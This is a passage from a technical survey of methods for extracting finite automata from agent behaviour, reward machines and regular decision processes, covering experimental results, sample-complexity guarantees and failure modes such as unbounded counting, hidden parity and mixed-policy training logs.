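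On Cho and colleagues' recordings, Alergia's machines had up to six times as many states, but with the same kinds of feature they predicted failure less well on eight of nine datasets. Cho and colleagues attribute this to having fewer observations for each state.

### From 57 states to seven

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues shortened two of their chains to make them readable. For the 57-state chain, they kept only the shortest paths to success and removed loops, which left seven states. The short version shows that the agent always explored first and that one discovery was crucial.

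For a 41-state chain, they kept only the most likely transitions from each state, removed states that could no longer lead to success, and merged every group of states that could all reach one another. This also left seven states, but they point out that one step that was important for success disappeared into a merged group.

Both short versions show only how the agent succeeds. Removing loops and dead ends also removes the places where it gets stuck, which someone trying to improve the agent would want to see. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand an agent better with these diagrams, but they plan to.

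They did test whether the chains contain useful information about the tasks. The original runs came from a language model with 284 billion parameters. Two much smaller models then attempted the same 12 scenarios, five times each, with different kinds of help based on the chains. The table gives the number of successes out of 60 runs.

| Help from the chain | Smaller model (8b) | Larger model (14b) |
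|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| The most common steps to success | 1 | 7 |
| A short strategy written by a large model | 5 | 7 |
| A longer guide written by a large model | 5 | 13 |
| One suggestion at a time, based on the current state | 17 | 23 |

In the last version, a program identifies the current state in the chain after each step the small model takes and suggests what to do next. This raised the success rate from 5% to 28% for one model and from 2% to 38% for the other, which shows that the chains preserve some useful information from the original runs.

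The test doesn't show that remembering earlier steps is what helped, because the program also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, and small models find single instructions easier to follow than long plans. A comparison with a machine that gives the same step-by-step help but remembers only the last step would show how much the additional history contributes.

### States built from an agent's variables

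Another option is to record variables from the software around the language model, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. Such variables can summarise distant history in a single number. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a decision tree, choosing at each split the yes-or-no test that most reduces uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next. Each leaf of the tree becomes a state, so one state might contain every moment at which the agent has written at least one file.

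The program then counts how often each tool call leads from one state to another. A model checker uses these counts to calculate the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure that any rule for choosing tools could achieve. A developer still has to decide which variables to record, and the states don't reflect history that affects none of them.

The evidence so far is a small demonstration with reading and writing files, using 1,000 randomly generated normal traces and 1,000 with unusual features. The program detected traces with an abnormal length or an abnormal balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some states group behaviour that should be separate. They have designed a procedure that would split such states when the model checker's result conflicts with the recordings, but they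 haven't built it yet.

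## Where does the approach break down?

Extraction can fail even when the algorithm works as intended. The behaviour may need more memory than any finite automaton has, or the history that matters may not affect the rewards. There may be too little data to distinguish two states, or the agent may have changed during the recording. The resulting diagram often looks normal, so an analyst needs to test it as well as read it.

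### Counting without a limit

Suppose a robot takes parts from a store during a shift and must return the same number before it leaves. An automaton needs a separate state for each number of parts the robot could have taken, so no finite automaton can describe the task if the robot can take any number of parts.

In practice, something usually limits how many parts the robot can have out at once. If its trolley holds 20 parts, 21 states are enough. Even without a trolley, an automaton that counts to 20 is right in every episode where the robot never has more than 20 parts out at once. The environment can also store the count. If the robot hangs a tag on a hook for each part it takes and removes one for each part it returns, it only has to see whether the hook is empty. Its policy is then finite, even though the number of parts is unlimited.

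An automaton extracted from the robot without tags would be a chain of states, where taking a part moves it forward one state and returning a part moves it back one. A reader might guess the rule from this shape, but couldn't tell whether the last state marks a real limit or just the highest count in the data.

Episodes in which the robot takes more parts than the automaton can count can show whether the limit comes from the robot or from the extraction. If the robot still returns the right number of parts, the automaton should have more counting states. If it starts making mistakes, the limit is in the robot, and the finite automaton may describe its behaviour better than the rule "return as many as you took".

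### Tracking a probability

An agent with an unreliable sensor may need to weigh evidence. Suppose the parcel shelf is either stocked or empty for the whole episode, and both are equally likely at first. Each sensor reading is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the sensor has read "stocked" a times and "empty" b times, the odds that the shelf is stocked are 4ᵃ⁻ᵇ to 1. The difference a − b can be any whole number, so an agent that reports the exact probability needs infinitely many memory values.

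An agent that only has to make a decision may need very few states, because the automaton only has to distinguish beliefs that lead to different behaviour. If the agent keeps checking until it is at least 99% sure either way, it stops when the difference reaches 4 or −4, where it is 99.6% sure. Nine states, one for each difference from −4 to 4, describe this agent exactly.

Some environments allow only a finite number of beliefs. Ronca and colleagues prove that for these environments, the function from histories to beliefs is an exact finite summary of the environment. One of their tests was an 8×8 grid in which the agent could not observe its position on 20% of steps. The agent could work out its position from its earlier moves, so the summary needed only the current cell. Their algorithm learned to behave optimally after about 500,000 episodes.

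If the hidden fact can change, old evidence matters less over time and a finite approximation works well. Suppose the shelf switches between stocked and empty with a probability of 10% at each step, and two histories lead to beliefs with different log-odds. A new sensor reading shifts both log-odds by the same amount, and the possibility of a switch then brings them at least 20% closer together. Rounding errors therefore shrink over time too. An automaton that rounds the log-odds to about 110 evenly spaced values always stays within 2.5 percentage points of the exact probability, although it may choose the wrong action when the probability is very close to a threshold.

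If the fact an agent is tracking never changes, old evidence keeps its full weight, and cutting off the count can cause large errors. Suppose the agent has seen 30 more readings of "stocked" than of "empty". It needs 30 contrary readings to return to even odds, but an automaton that stops counting at 10 reaches even odds after 10.

The number of states is a poor warning sign here. It may grow with the data, but Alergia's automata can do that even when the true automaton is small. The intervention test for wrongly merged histories works better. For this test, two histories with very different amounts of evidence behind them would each be followed by the same contrary readings. This would be a useful test of controllers for families of environments, where an agent may have to track which environment it is in. Hudák and colleagues' small controllers lost reward in such families.

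### History that the rewards don't reveal

As in the cookie domain, a reward machine can predict every reward and still omit history that the agent needs. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with a corridor and three rooms. The agent sees only which of the four areas it is in. It has to fetch a key from one room, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in the third room. Sitting down after reaching the toilet earns a reward of 1, while sitting down too early ends the episode with no reward.

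The smallest reward machine for this task has two states, one for before the toilet and one for after. It contains nothing about the key. An agent in the corridor with this machine as its only memory can't tell whether the locked room will open.

Wu and colleagues add a second automaton, called a transition machine, which reads the same symbols as the reward machine but outputs the next observation instead of the reward. In the example, going up from the corridor leads to the locked room if the agent has the key and back to the corridor if it doesn't, so the transition machine needs a state for each case.

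The DB-RPNI algorithm adapts RPNI to learn both the transition machine and the reward machine. Each node of the prefix tree stands for a sequence of symbols and stores the result that followed each pair of observation and action. The result is the next observation for the transition machine and the reward for the reward machine. Two nodes can't merge if the same pair led to different results.

The program learns the transition machine first, then adds that machine's state to every observation before learning the reward machine, so the reward machine doesn't have to account for changes in the dynamics. For example, if entering the locked room earned the reward, the same step from the corridor would earn 1 with the key and 0 without it. A reward machine learned alone would need a state for the key, even though the key affects only where the agent can go.

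The table compares the running times of this approach, the hidden Markov model of Abate and colleagues, and the integer program of Hyde and Santos.

| Grid | Transition and reward machines | Hidden Markov model | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, three stages | 1.3 s | 104 s | 5.3 s |
| 4×4, four stages | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5×5, five stages | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

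In a random 25×25 grid, the method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. When the observations left out the transition machine's state, the reward machine had 15 states if learned from 10,000 traces and 218 if learned from only 1,000. An agent that used both machines as memory learned the optimal policy.

A reward machine with unexpectedly many states can therefore indicate that the dynamics depend on history. But the machine in the key example has only two states, so nothing looks wrong. The method also works only in deterministic environments, because it would treat two random outcomes of the same action as a conflict.

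### Learning what changes the environment

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) presents TCIRL, a method that learns an automaton for the sequence of events that causes a change in the environment. The method handles random environments, but only if they change once and permanently.

One of their two tasks is a simplified gene therapy. The agent moves around a 5×5 grid with four gene sites and a cell that gives medicine. At first, the patient's symptoms have a 75% chance of getting worse at each step. Once the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, even with detours in between, the symptoms have the same chance of improving at each step instead. Medicine relieves symptoms immediately, but a second dose too soon ends the episode.

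The order of the visits determines whether the patient recovers, but the reward at each step depends only on the current symptoms, apart from a reward of 0 when the episode ends early. A reward machine with one state can therefore predict every reward, and a reader would wrongly conclude from it that history doesn't matter.

TCIRL can't observe the change directly, so it relies on markers, events that can happen only before the change or only after it. Here, a rise in symptoms shows that the change hasn't happened yet, and a fall that the medicine doesn't explain shows that it has. The training loop is the same as JIRP's, except that the counterexamples come from markers instead of rewards.

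A single marker is enough to classify the history before it, so the program doesn't have to estimate how often each outcome follows each history. But someone has to know the markers in advance.

In the second task, the agent controls the lights at three intersections. At each step, it either holds the red light where it is or advances it to the next intersection. Three hold-and-advance pairs in a row permanently increase congestion, so this time the agent has to avoid the change. The table gives each method's average return over 50 training runs.

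| Agent | Gene therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Q-learning with the correct automaton from the start | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| Q-learning without an automaton | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| Deep Q-network, last four frames | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Deep Q-network, current frame only | 10.6 | 29.3 |

All 50 therapy runs recovered the correct five-state automaton, in which site 3 and the medicine leave the state unchanged. The traffic runs all produced seven-state automata that correctly identified when the change had happened. These automata differed only after two advances in a row. Two advances in a row end the episode, so no later event could correct them.

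The traffic result doesn't show that an agent needs an automaton to do well. Corazza and colleagues also searched for simple repeating sequences of actions. One that requires memory of only the last four frames earned 63.2, compared with 68.3 for the best possible policy. The deep network had access to the same four frames but earned far less, so its low score came from failing to learn a good policy rather than from too little memory.

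TCIRL provably finds a correct automaton eventually, provided that the markers are reliable and episodes are long enough. Episodes of |S| · n² steps are always sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and n is the number of states in the smallest correct automaton. For the therapy task, this is about 62,500 steps, but episodes in the experiments stopped after 100. The results suggest that shorter episodes can be enough.

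A similar argument improves the guarantee for learning reward machines. If two reward machines differ on any possible sequence, they differ on one no longer than the number of environment states multiplied by the number of states in the first machine and the number in the second. For the parcel robot, that is 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 steps, compared with 191 under JIRP's original bound. For a four-state machine in the 108-cell office, it is 1,728 steps instead of more than 10³³.

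An analyst who has only a reward machine can check for this kind of failure without knowing any markers. The analyst groups the recorded steps by observation, automaton state and action, then splits each group by whether some earlier event had occurred. If the next observations differ between the two parts by more than chance would explain, the automaton is missing part of the history. In the therapy task, splitting by whether the agent had completed the sequence of visits would show symptoms rising in one part and falling in the other. The analyst still has to think of the right event to split by.

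### How much data the guarantees require

Even a small automaton can be hard to learn from recorded behaviour. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, gave what they believed was the first algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for regular decision processes. It explores with random actions, learns an automaton with probabilities on its transitions, and then plans with it. The guarantee depends on these quantities:

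| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | the number of automaton states |
| ρ, reachability | the smallest non-zero probability of reaching any given state within n steps |
| μ, distinguishability | a lower limit on how far two states differ: some continuation must be more likely from one than from the other by at least this much |
| η, degree of determinism | the smallest non-zero probability of any observation, given the history and action |
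| \|A\|, γ, Rₘₐₓ | the number of actions, the discount factor and the largest reward |
| ε, δ | the permitted loss of reward and the permitted probability of failure |

The definitions of ρ and μ assume that the agent chooses its actions at random. If the user supplies an upper limit n on the number of states, the expected number of steps grows no faster than

(|A| n |Σ| / ρη) · (1/μ² + n² |Σ|² |A|² Rₘₐₓ² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²))

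apart from logarithmic factors, where |Σ| is the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward. The 1/μ² term is the cost of telling states apart, and the other term in the brackets is the cost of estimating their probabilities accurately enough for planning. The formula gives an upper limit on growth, not a realistic sample size. With γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁶ alone is 10¹².

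If the number of states is unknown, the algorithm tries larger and larger limits on it. The guarantee is then much weaker because the bound contains 1/μ¹⁰ instead of 1/μ². Halving μ can multiply that part by 1,024.

Learning about rarely reached states takes many episodes, because the agent has to visit a state before it can learn anything about it. Suppose an episode has a 50% chance of ending at each of 20 steps, and the choice of action matters only after the last one. About one episode in a million gets that far, so a log of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly contain no information about that choice, even though the automaton has few states and a simple shape.

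States that barely differ are hard to tell apart, because detecting a difference of size μ takes about 1/μ² observations. Ronca and De Giacomo illustrate this with an agent that crosses a two-row corridor. An enemy guards each column and stands in the top row with one of two probabilities, which swap whenever the agent hits an enemy. If the two probabilities are 75% and 25% in every column, μ is 0.125 and 1/μ² is 64. If they are 51% and 49%, μ is 0.01 and 1/μ² is 10,000, even though the automaton has the same states and transitions.

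Experiments support this. Ronca and colleagues could lengthen the corridor to 64 columns in a version of the task where the states were easy to tell apart. Their algorithm did poorly on tasks with low distinguishability and failed to converge on some versions of a rotating maze and of a slot machine with an arm that breaks down. It also failed on tasks from Toro Icarte and colleagues, which have low distinguishability too. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method failed on Ronca and colleagues' tasks.

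Better exploration can help with states that are hard to reach. Ronca and colleagues' algorithm uses the part of the automaton it has already confirmed to plan a route to the edge of that part, then acts at random from there. This worked better than purely random actions on a slot machine where every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but it can't help someone who has only a fixed log.

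Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, study this offline setting, where the learner can't collect more data. They make two changes to an earlier algorithm, RegORL. One reduces the number of samples needed in environments that are simple in terms of formal languages, and the other reduces the memory needed for long horizons. Both come with guarantees on sample size, but no offline method can recover a state that is never reached in the log.

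Missing data are hard to detect from the automaton alone, because they usually lead to fewer states and a cleaner diagram. Learning automata from increasingly large portions of the log provides a partial check. If new states keep appearing, the data are probably insufficient, but a stable result doesn't rule out a state that the agent rarely visits. Finding such a state requires new episodes that steer the agent towards unfamiliar histories.

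### Hidden parity

Some small automata are hard to learn even with plenty of data. Ronca and De Giacomo show this with a parity task. The environment shows the agent a sequence of random bits, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even. The environment then reveals the answer, but flips it with a small probability.

With 100 bits, about 200 states are enough, because the automaton only has to track its place in the sequence and whether the count so far is odd or even. But it is almost impossible to tell these states apart using random traces. After the first bit, the probability of any particular continuation differs between states by less than one in 10²⁹. Looking at a few positions at a time doesn't help either, because if any secret position is left out, the answer is still equally likely to be odd or even.

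The flipped answers prevent the learner from finding the secret positions by solving a system of linear equations. No known algorithm can find them in polynomial time, and cryptographers commonly assume that none exists. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still relies on a version of this assumption. If the assumption holds, no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn regular decision processes in polynomial time without a dependence on μ.

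The obstacle is computing time rather than data. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a few hundred episodes contain enough information to identify the secret positions, but the obvious way to find them is to check all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of positions.

An automaton learned from random traces would probably treat the final answer as random, and its diagram would not reveal the mistake. If a trained agent has already learned the rule, however, an analyst can recover the secret positions by running the agent's network on one sequence of 100 bits, then flipping each bit in turn and checking whether the guess changes. If the agent always follows the rule, these 101 runs are enough to find all the positions. Explaining an agent can therefore be far easier than learning its environment, as long as the analyst can choose the agent's inputs.

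### Several policies in one log

Logs from training contain the behaviour of many policies, because the agent changes as it learns. Suppose an untrained parcel robot goes left half the time when it is in the middle of the corridor and carrying nothing, while the trained robot always goes left. A log with equal amounts of data from each gives a 75% probability of going left, which may not describe the robot at any point in its training.

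A log that combines episodes from different stages of training can even make the agent appear to have memory that it lacks. Suppose the office has two doors, and the robot always uses the left one in the first half of training and the right one in the second half. It doesn't need to remember anything to choose a door. But in the combined log, the first door used in an episode perfectly predicts every later one. A state-merging algorithm would create separate states for the two doors, and a reader would conclude that the robot remembers its first choice and repeats it.

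No published study appears to have measured how much an agent's changes during training distort the automata extracted from it, but Corazza and colleagues' experiments show how large those changes can be. They paused training every 1,000 steps and tested each agent on the same 50 episodes. In the therapy task, the deep Q-networks that saw four frames were still unstable at the end of training. During the last 20 tests, 39 of the 50 fell at least once from triggering the patient's recovery in at least 90% of episodes to triggering it in 20% or fewer. Every TCIRL agent stayed at 98% or above.

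All the TCIRL traffic agents first learned policies that caused the congestion in most episodes, then learned to avoid it. From step 165,000 onwards, none of them caused it in most episodes. An automaton extracted from the whole training log would therefore combine two opposite strategies.

The agent's memory can change during training too. TCIRL replaced its automaton an average of 2.2 times in the therapy task and 4.6 times in the traffic task, with the last replacements occurring by steps 80,000 and 29,000 respectively. States with the same number may therefore have different meanings in automata from different stages of training. After each replacement, the program gave every new state the action values of the old state that shared the most recorded histories with it. When the researchers turned off this transfer and restarted exploration each time, average returns over the first 100,000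 steps were 15.5 points lower in therapy and 4.5 points lower in traffic, but final returns hardly changed.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the agent and record new episodes, which gives one automaton for one policy. If only the training log exists, the analyst can check when the agent visited each state. In the two-door example, all visits to the "left door" state would come from the first half of the log. This would suggest that the state reflects a stage of training rather than something the robot remembers.

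Freezing the agent doesn't stop the environment from changing. TCIRL can represent a change caused by recorded events, but not an outside change that leaves no event in the trace, such as a new shelf-restocking schedule. After such a change, an automaton of the agent's policy may still be correct even though an automaton of the task or environment is outdated.

Rising prediction errors on new episodes would show that something has changed, but not whether it was the agent or the environment. Replaying old histories through the current network can distinguish the two. If its action probabilities differ from those recorded at the time, the agent has changed. If they match, the environment is the more likely cause.
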